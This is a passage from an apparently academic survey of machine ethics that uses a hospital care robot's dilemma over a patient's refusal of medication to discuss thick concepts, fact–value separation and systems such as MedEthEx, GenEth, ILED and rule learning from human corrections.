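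English judges have asked the same question, along with others. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion after a car accident. According to The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency*, the Court of Appeal told doctors to consider whether shock, pain or drugs had affected the patient's capacity to decide, whether outside influences had overborne the decision, and whether the patient meant it to apply to the circumstances that arose. The autonomy test covers the last of these but not outside influence. Miss T's mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, Miss T was not, and the court agreed that the hospital could lawfully give her blood. "My mother wants me to refuse" can be a coherent reason, so the principle would protect the refusal unless somebody first decided that it wasn't really Miss T's own.

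### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call "cruel", "generous" and "selfish" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. An act is selfish only if the agent gives a certain priority to themselves over others, and calling it selfish normally criticises it. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate without describing much.

"Coerced" and "freely" seem to belong on the list. "Harm" may too if it means damage to health, which *Making Intelligence* (2022) counts as a thick concept, used both to describe an organism's condition and to rate how desirable that condition is. So even the robot's statement that harm begins at 13:00 may contain a value judgement.

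R. M. Hare held that a thick concept is a neutral description with an evaluation attached. If Hare was right, fact generation can report the description and leave the evaluation to the rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) observes that anyone who tries to spell out thick concepts naturally has to assume that the two components can be separated. Hilary Putnam denied that they can. In a passage that Mises Wire quotes, he holds that nobody can say what the descriptive meaning of "cruel" is without using the word itself.

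John McDowell's argument for a similar conclusion has two premises:

1. If a concept splits into an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same cases, then an outsider could learn to pick out those cases without understanding the evaluation.
2. No outsider could do that, because applying the concept to new cases requires a grasp of its evaluative point.
3. So no concept of this kind splits in that way.

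The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Part of the evidence for it is that people struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of cruelty. This gives the premise some support, but the failure of past attempts doesn't prove that every attempt must fail.

"The patient refused freely" does badly on this test. The Belmont Report, an influential American guide to research ethics, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance, which sounds descriptive. But its definition of undue influence, quoted in *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword*, refers to an offer that is "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper". A machine could detect the offer without being able to tell whether it was improper.

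Threats are not much easier to identify without ethical judgement. Suppose the patient's daughter says that she will stop visiting unless the patient gives up the pills. If she owes her parent the visits, this looks like a threat. If the visits are a favour, she may only be attaching a condition to them. Philosophers such as Alan Wertheimer measure threats against a moralised baseline, meaning how people ought to treat each other, not how they usually do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also accepts that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. On such a view, fact generation can't identify a threat until somebody has specified what the daughter owes.

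*Voluntariness of requests for assisted suicide*, a German article from January 2026, notes that everyone decides under some outside influence and that voluntariness comes in degrees, yet somebody has to answer yes or no. The threshold can depend on the stakes. In *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*, Lord Donaldson held that a patient's capacity must be commensurate with the gravity of the decision. Conversely, *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder* reports that decisions clearly in a patient's best interests require less competence. A patient with the same understanding in both cases might therefore count as competent to accept a pill but not to refuse it. To produce the "fact" of competence, the robot must already have some view of which choice is better for the patient.

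Some arguments about thick concepts do not undermine separation. Philippa Foot argued that whatever causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude, so a plain description can establish an evaluation. That would break Hume's Law, but a designer might welcome it, because fact generation could then derive rudeness from neutral observations. The usual reply is that, by the same reasoning, anyone who notices an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd, but a person can notice one without condemning it.

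Other philosophers accept that outsiders can't apply thick concepts but still maintain that the descriptive and evaluative components are distinct. On Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka's analysis, to call a distribution "just" is to say that it is good and that certain properties of how it distributes things make it good, without saying which properties. Description and evaluation are then separate parts of the meaning, but nobody can identify the just distributions without a view about what makes distributions good. This may well be enough to defend Hare's side of the philosophical debate, but it doesn't let a designer separate the two in a program, because the fact generator has to identify which distributions are just.

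### Noticing what matters

Iris Murdoch described a woman who finds her daughter-in-law vulgar, looks again with more care and less jealousy, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple, though the daughter-in-law hasn't changed. Murdoch thought that much of moral life consists of this kind of attention, which takes place before anyone chooses an action. McDowell similarly thought that a kind person uses a trained sensitivity to what situations require, rather than a rule that somebody could write out in full.

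In the care robot's case, an experienced nurse might notice that a patient who usually argues glanced at the daughter this morning before saying only "no, thank you". The camera also recorded the glance, but a detector not built to look for pressure would discard it. This is a good argument that fact generation needs moral skill, but a weaker one against having a separate fact generator. A network might learn the skill from cases that nurses have labelled, though the labels would then contain the nurses' ethical judgements.

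People label facts differently depending on what they think they are doing. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers then counted an item as a violation if it was labelled as having any prohibited feature. Another group saw the code and judged directly whether the item violated it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labelled each item.

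The mechanical procedure produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically agree. The share of labels indicating a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and pets, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. People who were judging violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the fact-finders about the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels found too many violations, and the loss of accuracy was comparable to corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

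Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement can't be neatly decomposed into predicting facts and applying rules. They also suggest a milder explanation that fits their results: people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. If that explains the whole effect, a design with separate parts can allow for it by passing on probabilities and giving the rule a high threshold. But it can't safely use yes-or-no labels from people who have never seen the rule. A nurse filling in a log might tick "under pressure" for a patient, even though the same nurse would never set aside the patient's refusal for that reason.

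### Relevant facts and the theories that need them

Even if all facts were neutral, there would be too many to give a machine. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, accept that no description of a situation can be exhaustive, so somebody has to select the facts that matter before a machine can judge the situation. They include only facts whose values change as a result of the machine's decision.

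That would leave out the free refusal, because nothing the robot does at 11:00 can change whether the patient refused freely at 9:00. It would also leave out past promises. A utilitarian might not mind, but anyone who thinks consent matters in itself would lose the most important fact in the case because of what looks like a technical convenience.

Which facts to select depends partly on the ethical theory. When a patient refuses a dose, a utilitarian rule requires estimates of how much harm missing it will do and how much another reminder will annoy the patient. Whether the patient refused freely matters in itself under a rule about consent, but a utilitarian rule might use it only to predict how resentful the patient will be.

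The doctrine of double effect needs facts of another type. In the version that Bonnemains and colleagues use, the decision must be good or neutral in itself, no harm may be an end or a means to the good result, and the harm must be proportionate to the good. Suppose the robot notifies a nurse, who learns about the refusal and persuades the patient to take the pill. The loss of privacy is the means by which help arrives. If that loss counts as a harm, the doctrine forbids the call, however small the loss. A list of outcomes, "privacy lost, illness avoided", doesn't contain this information, because the doctrine depends on which outcome brought about the other. (Berreby and colleagues try to supply it through models of action and causation that contain no ethics.)

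Intention is harder to represent. Bonnemains and colleagues leave it out and assume that their machine never wishes for anything bad to happen. That is a fair simplification for a robot but not for the daughter, because whether the refusal was free could depend on whether she meant to frighten her parent or was only voicing a worry.

### Locating the subjective choices in a dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues claim that writing ethics in a formal language shows more precisely where the subjectivity is, not that it removes it. They demonstrate this with a military drone sent to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone gets there, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which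 case the missile harms the civilians.

The model describes the situation with four facts: whether the humans are safe, whether the drone is intact, whether it has reached its goal and whether the factory is safe. These are the same in every row of the table.

| Theory and setting | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no ranking of people against goods | Undetermined | Undetermined |
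| Utilitarian, people rank above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological, with both decisions entered as good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, harm to civilians must be proportionate to at least one benefit | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, harm to civilians must be proportionate to every benefit | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The last two rows differ only in how the model extends comparisons between single facts to sets of facts. The researchers assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. The choice between two formulas then determines whether destroying the launcher is acceptable, and a programmer might easily take that choice for a mathematical detail.

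Other ethical choices look like facts. Double effect rules out blocking the missile because the model lists the drone's destruction as a negative fact, and that destruction is the means of saving the civilians. If somebody listed it as neutral, the means would no longer be a harm, and blocking the missile would pass all three conditions. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves wonder whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake. The deontological verdicts likewise depend entirely on whether somebody entered each decision as good, neutral or bad. "Humans harmed" covers anything from a few bruises to many deaths, so a rule that ranks people above goods treats all these harms alike.

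The exercise partly supports both sides. The ranking of people above goods and the formula for comparing sets are ethical choices that a designer could store with the rules, as supporters of separation would want. But the choice of four facts and the decision to treat "harmed" as a single value shape the description before any rule applies. Bonnemains and colleagues trace this influence back to the people who select and calibrate the sensors.

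### Keeping a boundary anyway

One way to defend the boundary is to replace thick words in the interface with descriptive criteria. A common list of criteria for competence has four abilities: understanding the information, retaining it, appreciating the significance of the decision and communicating that decision. For coercion, *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare* quotes a definition that requires an intended and credible threat that displaces the person's self-directed course of action. The robot could report on each criterion without using the word "freely".

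The objection is that no such list matches the concept. A patient can lack freedom without having been threatened. Lord Donaldson, in a passage quoted by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, asked whether a patient might be refusing merely "for a quiet life". If the criteria include such family pressure, they will also cover patients who have opinionated relatives but have made up their own minds. Official status is no better a substitute. *“Involuntary” and “Voluntary” in Psychiatric, Behavioral, and Mental Health Services*, a 2025 review of definitions, found sources that distinguish "coerced voluntaries", who signed themselves in under pressure from others, from "uncoerced involuntaries", who wanted to be in hospital. Criteria from one setting also don't always suit another. *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities* describes how courts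 have declined to apply the approach used for property and contracts directly to medical decisions.

Still, a robot needs only criteria that give the right answer often enough, not a definition of freedom, and the objection doesn't rule out such criteria. But to measure how often they are right, someone has to judge which refusals in a sample were free, and that person will be using the thick concept of freedom.

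Designers can also use the rules to determine which facts the machine gathers. In Kim and colleagues' ambulance example, the principle determines what anyone needs to find out about drivers. This approach deals well with the problem of relevance and with much of the problem of competing theories, since a robot that switches to double effect starts requesting information about means. It helps little with thick concepts. Rosalind Hursthouse defends moral rules worded in thick terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "Don't do what is disloyal" as an example. A machine with that rule would query its fact generator about whether an action is disloyal, so the fact generator would have to make the ethical judgement. Moral particularists would also doubt that any list of questions drawn up in advance could be complete.

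The remaining option is to accept value-laden facts and record who set the criteria. Fact generation might output "refused freely, by the criteria that the ward's ethics committee adopted in March". Similarly, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that producers of training data disclose the exact questions they asked the labellers. This option seems the most realistic of the three replies, and it is compatible with Parnas's account of modules, which requires a stated interface and replaceable parts but not neutral facts. If the committee came to think the criteria too strict, it could replace them and leave the rules alone. The drawback is that part of the ethics is now outside the rules. Two hospitals could install the same rule, "respect a free refusal", and treat identical patients differently because their criteria differ. Nobody could discover the reason by reading the rule.

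## How the ethical rules are produced

A hospital robot can get a rule such as "respect a free refusal" in three ways. A person can write the rule, a program can derive it from cases that experts have judged, or the robot can learn it from people who correct it and explain why.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who is responsible for the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | A law, a professional code or an ethical theory | Rules in a formal language | The authors of the source and whoever translated it |
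| Learning from judged cases | Descriptions of cases, each with an expert verdict | A general principle that fits the verdicts | The experts, and whoever chose and described the cases |
| Learning from corrections | An objection to something the machine did, with a reason | A new rule, or a new ranking of existing rules | The people with the authority to object |

### Writing rules from codes and theories

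A professional code is usually not the easiest source of ethical rules, even though it already consists of rules. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, shows why with examples from a company's customer service code, which requires all correspondence to be "easy to understand, professional and accurate". Such terms are open-textured, meaning they have clear cases but no definition settles in advance what else they cover. If an employee truthfully tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials, the message is accurate, but nobody can deduce from the code whether it is professional.

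The code lacks intermediate rules that connect "professional" to particular remarks. Dyoub and colleagues think experts could never write enough of these rules to cover every situation. Codes also contain obligations that can conflict, such as honesty and courtesy towards competitors.

The care robot has the same problem. A nursing code might require nurses to respect informed refusals and to protect patients from harm. A programmer who turns this into "remind the patient at most twice" has made an ethical decision that the people who wrote the nursing code never discussed, and it would be hard to say who is responsible for it.

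Ethical theories are no more specific. Thomas Powers has considered how a machine might build its own rules with a Kantian test like the one in the ambulance example, and check each new rule for contradictions with those it has already accepted. But if two rules contradict each other, the machine keeps the earlier one, and it isn't clear why the order should matter morally.

Whatever the source, the formal language has to allow exceptions. Dyoub and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a rule has the form

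$$H \leftarrow A_1, \ldots, A_m, \ \text{not } A_{m+1}, \ldots, \text{not } A_n.$$

$H$ holds if $A_1$ to $A_m$ hold and the program can safely assume that the rest are false. For the care robot, somebody might write

$$\text{accept} \leftarrow \text{refused}, \ \text{not } \text{seriousHarm}.$$

The robot then accepts a refusal unless it has reason to think that serious harm will follow. Researchers have used the same method to model Kant's ban on lying together with Benjamin Constant's objection to it. In their model, a general rule forbids lying except where telling the truth would violate another duty.

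### MedEthEx

Experts often agree about particular cases even when they can't state the rule behind their verdicts. MedEthEx, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built in the mid-2000s, relies on this agreement. It handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has rejected a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

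MedEthEx uses three duties from biomedical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm to the patient and promoting the patient's welfare. The philosopher W. D. Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning that each normally binds but can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and the program was meant to supply one.

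Each option gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to 2 (full satisfaction) for each duty. This allows only 18 different cases in which one option is better than the other. The researchers gave the program four of them, with verdicts drawn from a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. From these it learned the principle that it should challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to promote welfare. The principle gave the right answer in the other 14 cases.

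This is a good result for four examples. But the researchers had already fixed the duties, the scale and the two options, so no new factor could decide any of the 14 cases. They also assumed, without a survey, that bioethicists agree with the verdicts.

### GenEth, case by case

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) removes most of these restrictions. The program starts with no features or duties and acquires them in a dialogue with an ethicist. If a feature is present in the better option or absent from the worse one, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. If the feature is present in the worse option or absent from the better one, it infers a duty to minimise it.

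For each duty $d$, the program subtracts the score of one option from the score of the other and obtains a difference $\Delta d$. The principle it learns is a list of clauses, each of which sets minimum values for these differences:

$$p(a_1, a_2) \leftarrow (\Delta d_1 \geq v_{1,1} \wedge \cdots \wedge \Delta d_n \geq v_{n,1}) \vee \cdots \vee (\Delta d_1 \geq v_{1,m} \wedge \cdots \wedge \Delta d_n \geq v_{n,m}).$$

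Option $a_1$ is preferable to $a_2$ if at least one clause is satisfied. GenEth learns through a form of inductive logic programming, in which a program produces logical rules from examples. It begins with a principle so general that every option is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum values until the principle excludes all the wrong verdicts. Whenever raising them would also exclude a right verdict, it adds a clause.

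For example, nurses could compare the care robot reminding the patient with it accepting the refusal. Here $H$ is harm prevented and $U$ is autonomy respected, each scored from −1 to 1.

In the first case, the patient declines a vitamin tablet that makes no difference to their health, and the nurses prefer to accept the refusal rather than remind the patient. Accepting scores 0 for $H$ and 1 for $U$, and reminding scores 0 and −1, so the differences in favour of accepting are $\Delta H = 0$ and $\Delta U = 2$. GenEth also stores the reverse comparison, (0, −2), as an example of a wrong verdict. Requiring $\Delta U \geq -1$ is enough to exclude it.

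The second case is the missed dose at 11:00. Here the nurses prefer a reminder, which scores 1 for $H$ and −1 for $U$, against −1 and 1 for accepting. The differences are (2, −2), which the existing principle gets wrong. The revised principle has two clauses:

$$\Delta H \geq 1 \quad \text{or} \quad (\Delta H \geq -1 \ \text{and} \ \Delta U \geq -1).$$

Preventing more harm now always wins.

Then the patient declines a tablet for a mild headache. A headache is also a harm, so the scores are the same as for the missed dose, but this time the nurses prefer to accept the refusal. No principle can give both verdicts for the same scores, and GenEth detects the contradiction. If the nurses stand by both verdicts, they have to add a feature they left out or distinguish degrees of an existing one. They decide that the missed dose does much more harm than the headache and extend the scale for $H$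 to run from −2 to 2.

| Case | Preferred option | $\Delta H$ | $\Delta U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin tablet | Accept | 0 | 2 |
| Missed dose at 11:00 | Remind | 4 (previously 2) | −2 |
| Headache tablet | Accept | −2 | 2 |

The method now gives

$$\Delta H \geq 3 \quad \text{or} \quad (\Delta H \geq -3 \ \text{and} \ \Delta U \geq -1).$$

Under this rule, the robot should remind the patient if doing so prevents much more harm, and otherwise accept the refusal. The headache changed both the rule and the facts the robot has to supply, since it must now distinguish serious harm from mild harm.

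The new principle can still produce a contradiction. If a reminder is better than accepting by exactly 3 for harm and worse by 2 for autonomy, it satisfies the first clause. But accepting, with differences of −3 and 2, satisfies the second, so each option counts as preferable to the other. GenEth keeps its principles as general as the cases allow, and only another judged case can resolve this contradiction.

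The same thing happens, with worse consequences, in Anderson and Anderson's own example. They gave GenEth six cases about whether a car should take control from its driver. One clause of the resulting principle ranks an option higher if it better keeps the car in its lane, whatever its other effects. Another does the same for preventing imminent harm. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the principle ranks swerving above hitting the pedestrian and also ranks hitting the pedestrian above swerving. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and a person's safety. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases can't cover every interaction and that more would refine the principle.

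They chose this form of learning over a weighted sum of duties because they had already proved that fixed weights can't express some of the relationships between duties. They also wanted to be able to trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. They think time and probability affect the scores and may not belong in the principle, so the component that supplies the scores should handle them. This suits a design with separate parts, although it requires a lot of that component. Whoever scores a second reminder −1 for autonomy instead of −2 makes an ethical judgement before GenEth begins.

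### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a person's. Anderson and Anderson adapted the idea by asking whether ethicists would choose the same actions as their program, GenEth. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched GenEth's. On each question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth.

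The percentage somewhat overstates the program's performance. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers (about 85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. In addition, about 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned. On those, the test measures whether other ethicists share the verdicts the program was given, not whether it can extend them to new cases.

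The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, the domain closest to the care robot's refusal. Anderson and Anderson think that machines are less likely to work in this domain because it is so sensitive, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They also expect more agreement if the questions point more clearly to the ethical features. Agreement probably would improve, but partly because the questions would identify features that the ethicists would otherwise have to notice themselves.

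### Learning rules with exceptions from labelled conversations

Dyoub and colleagues describe the earlier systems as adding up weighted duties, although GenEth doesn't do this, and they doubt that duties can be measured on a scale from −2 to 2. Their own method needs no scores. A trainer describes what an employee said to a customer as a list of facts and labels the answer ethical or unethical, and the program searches for a rule that connects the facts to the label. The learned rules are written in answer set programming, so they can have exceptions and work alongside rules written by hand, such as one against giving incorrect information.

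In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. The trainer labels this unethical. A learning program called XHAIL then works in three steps. It collects the verdicts it has to explain, attaches every permitted fact to each one as a possible condition, and deletes as many conditions as it can while still getting all the examples right. The result is

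$$\text{unethical}(V) \leftarrow \text{sensitiveSlogan}(V), \ \text{not\_relevant}(V), \ \text{answer}(V).$$

The rule that an answer is unethical if it uses an irrelevant sensitive slogan is sensible, and a manager could read it. But the examples don't show that both conditions are needed. There were five examples, four of them placeholders with names such as "xxx". The three unethical answers had both faults and the two acceptable ones had neither, so either condition alone would have separated them. To learn that both matter, the program would need an example of an irrelevant remark without a slogan, or of a slogan in reply to a customer who had asked about the environment.

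Two more cases produced rules against criticising competitors and against giving one client's information to another without authorisation. The last step of the search took 0.055 seconds for the first rule alone and 8.8 seconds for all three. Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that XHAIL scales poorly and has to relearn everything whenever a new case arrives.

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) therefore switch to ILED, a program that revises its existing rules. Its first case is a product advertised, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. From this one example, ILED produces a rule that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable answer backed by evidence, it narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. Two later messages both exploit emotions, but only one spreads a false belief. The trainer labels that one unethical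 and the other acceptable. ILED then adds a rule against spreading false beliefs but none against exploiting emotions.

That last label matters because the paper gives manipulating customers through fear or sadness as an example of unethical conduct. The trainer may have meant a harmless appeal to emotion, but the fact "exploits emotions" doesn't distinguish such an appeal from manipulation. These are small demonstrations, and the researchers had not yet tested either system in real conversations.

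### Reasons as default rules

When a label marks an answer as wrong, the program still has to work out why. People usually give the reason when they correct each other. To use such reasons, a machine needs a way to store them so that some can outweigh others, and several designs take their method from the philosopher John Horty.

Horty treats a reason as the premise of a default rule $X \to Y$, where $X$ is a fact and $Y$ what it supports. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which applies this to artificial moral agents, starts from Horty's default theory $\langle W, D, < \rangle$. $W$ contains the facts, $D$ the default rules, and $<$ ranks some rules above others. The agent has to find a set of rules $S$ that it can consistently act on. Given $S$, a rule is

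- *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of $S$;
- *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of its conclusion;
- *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority supports the opposite.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. $S$ is acceptable (Horty's term is "proper") if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given $S$.

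At 11:00 the care robot might have two rules, $\delta_1$: refusal → accept, and $\delta_2$: harm soon → remind. The facts trigger both rules, but the robot can't both accept and remind. Without a ranking, $\{\delta_1\}$ and $\{\delta_2\}$ are each acceptable, because adopting either rule puts the other in conflict with it. If $\delta_2$ ranks higher, it defeats $\delta_1$, and only $\{\delta_2\}$ remains acceptable.

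*Reasons as Defaults* (2007) refines this approach by allowing the ranking itself to result from reasoning, so a ward's policy could determine which rule has priority that day. It also allows one reason to remove another from consideration without outweighing it. If the patient was delirious at 9:00, the refusal may provide no reason to accept it, rather than a weak one.

### Building a theory of reasons from corrections

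In Lisa Dargasz's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, the agent's ethical rules are default rules, and it starts with none. A "moral judge", who could be one person or a group, watches the agent. If the agent neglects an obligation, the judge gives it the obligation and the fact that was the reason for it. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it is new and ranks that rule above all the rules it had just acted on.

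For example, if the robot has only $\delta_1$ and accepts the refusal at 11:00, a nurse can object that it should have reminded the patient because harm was close. The robot then adds $\delta_2$ and ranks it above $\delta_1$. This takes one correction, whereas GenEth would need scores for both options.

A careless reason can make the rules worse, though. Suppose the robot later nags the patient about the headache tablet and the nurse objects, "You should have accepted, because the patient refused." The algorithm in the thesis adds to the ranking but never removes anything from it, so $\delta_1$ now ranks both above and below $\delta_2$. Each rule defeats the other, so neither is binding, and the robot recognises no obligation in either situation. If the nurse had said "because it's only a headache", the robot would have added a third rule above $\delta_2$ and kept the existing order of the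 other two.

Dargasz tested a prototype in the simulated world with the bridge, where the agent delivers a package across a seven-by-seven grid. One person walks across the bridge, where the agent might push them into the water, and another may fall in from the shore. The judge was a hard-coded program that gave feedback based on the rules about rescuing and pushing, with rescue ranked higher. After 100 rounds of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the ranking. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent in the usual way, with a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and not pushing.

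| Test of 1,000 rounds | Rounds with somebody in the water | Successful rescues | Rounds with a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with reasons | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Agent with combined reward | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Agent with reasons, always starting in the conflict, 10% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| The same, 30% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

In the first test, the agent with reasons pushed somebody in exactly the 44 rounds where its two obligations conflicted, as the judge had taught it to. The other agent pushed nobody, because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the person on the shore would fall and waited there, which is why it made more rescues.

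Dargasz regards this as overfitting, since a real robot wouldn't know how long somebody can stay afloat. The objection to the second agent is fair, but it doesn't show that pushing was right. The last two rows use random drowning times and a 50% chance that a collision pushes the person in. When the risk of drowning tripled, the agent kept the same priority and pushed people in more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz sees some merit in a ranking that doesn't shift with every small change in the odds, but also considers the neglect of consequences a limitation.

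The agent and the judge also interpreted the rule about pushing in different ways. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge, while the agent had learned from a separate reward only to avoid collisions.

This shows that the method can copy a theory with two rules and one ranking from a program that already contains it. Real judges would be less consistent than the program. The thesis leaves open who should have the authority to correct the agent, but suggests involving ethicists and starting with some widely accepted reasons. It warns against simply following public opinion.

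### Language models as rule writers

Language models could produce the intermediate rules that ethical codes lack. *ABDA-NL* already uses one to formalise rules that a user has stated. A model could also draft hundreds of candidate rules from a nursing code, many more than a committee would be willing to write.

The difficulty is that a faithful translation can still contain a choice that nobody noticed. Take the sentence "Accept a refusal unless serious harm would follow." Answer set programming has two kinds of negation, so a model might write either

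$$\text{accept} \leftarrow \text{refused}, \ \text{not } \text{seriousHarm} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{accept} \leftarrow \text{refused}, \ \neg\text{seriousHarm}.$$

The first rule applies if the robot has no evidence of serious harm, while the second requires evidence that the harm would not be serious. They give the same result as long as the medical record is complete. If the record is missing, the robot accepts the refusal under the first rule and does nothing under the second. A nurse who approves the English sentence has not chosen between the two rules.

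Testing a rule on judged cases is a better check than rereading it. The hospital could run each draft on cases that nurses have already decided, much as GenEth tests its clauses, and review those where the drafts disagree. The cases should include one with a missing record. Nurses have to supply the verdicts, because a model that misinterprets "serious harm" when writing the rule will probably misinterpret it the same way when judging the cases. Someone also has to sign off on the result so that it is clear who made the decision.

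### The particularist objection

Moral particularists doubt that any of these methods can produce true general rules. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, starts from the claim that reasons are holistic: a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. That I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back to you, but not if you had stolen it from a library. The argument then runs:

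1. The moral force of every feature depends on the context.
2. A general moral principle gives a feature the same force in every context.
3. So there are no true general moral principles.

The same thing can happen with the care robot. A refusal normally counts against another reminder. But some patients know they become confused in the mornings and agree in advance that the robot should ask again if they refuse a dose then. For them, a morning refusal is a reason for another reminder.

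GenEth can't represent this directly. It treats every feature as something to maximise or minimise, so respect for autonomy always counts in favour of an option. The nurses would have to redefine the feature, for instance by scoring a reminder as respectful when the patient has asked for it. That may well be the right description, but the exception would then be in the nurses' scoring rather than in the principle.

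Default rules work better because the robot can have one rule that a refusal is a reason to accept it, another that a prior agreement removes this reason, and a third that a refusal together with such an agreement is a reason to give a reminder. A refusal can then support opposite actions in different cases, even though all three rules are general and apply to every patient. The second step of the argument is therefore false if principles can be defaults. *Reasons as Defaults* applies its account to Dancy's argument, and Dyoub and colleagues likewise recommend rules with exceptions to reconcile general principles with particular cases.

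Some particularists also accept default reasons, which they explain as reasons that hold in normal circumstances. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that "normal" can't simply mean "in most cases". How often a default reason holds depends on what the world happens to be like, which no theory of reasons should try to settle, so the existence of default reasons doesn't favour particularism over its rivals. Engineers likewise can't establish that a refusal is a reason just by finding that nine out of ten refusals on one ward deserve respect, because that frequency is a fact about the ward's patients.

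The particularist can fall back on the more practical claim that the list of exceptions has no end. If any feature could matter in some context, no vocabulary of facts will ever be large enough. *Turning on Default Reasons* discusses the worry that this view "flattens the moral landscape", because pain and the colour of somebody's shoelaces would then differ only in how often they matter. The paper finds that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are implausible or don't remove the worry, and it proposes giving up the idea that anything can be a reason. If that is right, an engineer can at least start with a fairly short list of features.

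How quickly the exceptions run out is partly an empirical question, and the little evidence available is mixed. In GenEth's driving example, four of the five cases after the first forced a change to the principle, so it was still changing. But most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question in the Ethical Turing Test, including those it hadn't learned from. The questions covered four narrow domains, and a particularist would want to know what happens when somebody outside the project writes the cases.

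## How an action is chosen from facts and rules

Even if the nurses have agreed on their rules and the care robot has every fact the rules need, each of its three options may still have a drawback. Accepting the refusal risks harm, a reminder puts pressure on the patient, and notifying a nurse means acting without the patient's knowledge. The decision module therefore needs a method for choosing among imperfect options. Most existing systems veto some options, rank options by the principles they violate, or add up scores.

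### Vetoes

The best-known veto is the ethical governor from Arkin's group, which forbids a proposed action if it breaks any of the governor's prohibitions or obligations. If the action passes, the governor looks for the way of carrying it out that best achieves the aim with the least incidental harm. It needs this second step because a veto only shortens the list of options, and something else has to pick from what remains. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, apply the same idea to whole policies. Their system solves

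$$\text{maximise } V^\pi \ \text{ subject to } \ \rho(\pi),$$

where $V^\pi$ measures how well the policy $\pi$ performs the task and $\rho(\pi)$ is true if the policy satisfies a moral principle. GRACE's Decision-Making Module works in a similar way.

A veto rules out forbidden actions, however well they would accomplish the task. But it treats all permitted actions alike, including those that barely pass.

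### Ethan's ordering of plans

Ethan, the agent for unmanned aircraft, treats its ethical concerns as soft constraints, which it may violate if every alternative is worse. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe an early prototype in which each concern has a rank, with higher ranks for more serious violations. Ethan assumes that its ordinary plans are ethical. If none applies, or if they have failed, it requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each plan with the concerns it might violate. Ethan then compares the plans:

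1. The plan whose most serious violation has the lower rank is better.
2. If those ranks are equal, the plan with fewer violations at that rank is better.
3. If the numbers are equal too, Ethan compares the next rank down, and so on.

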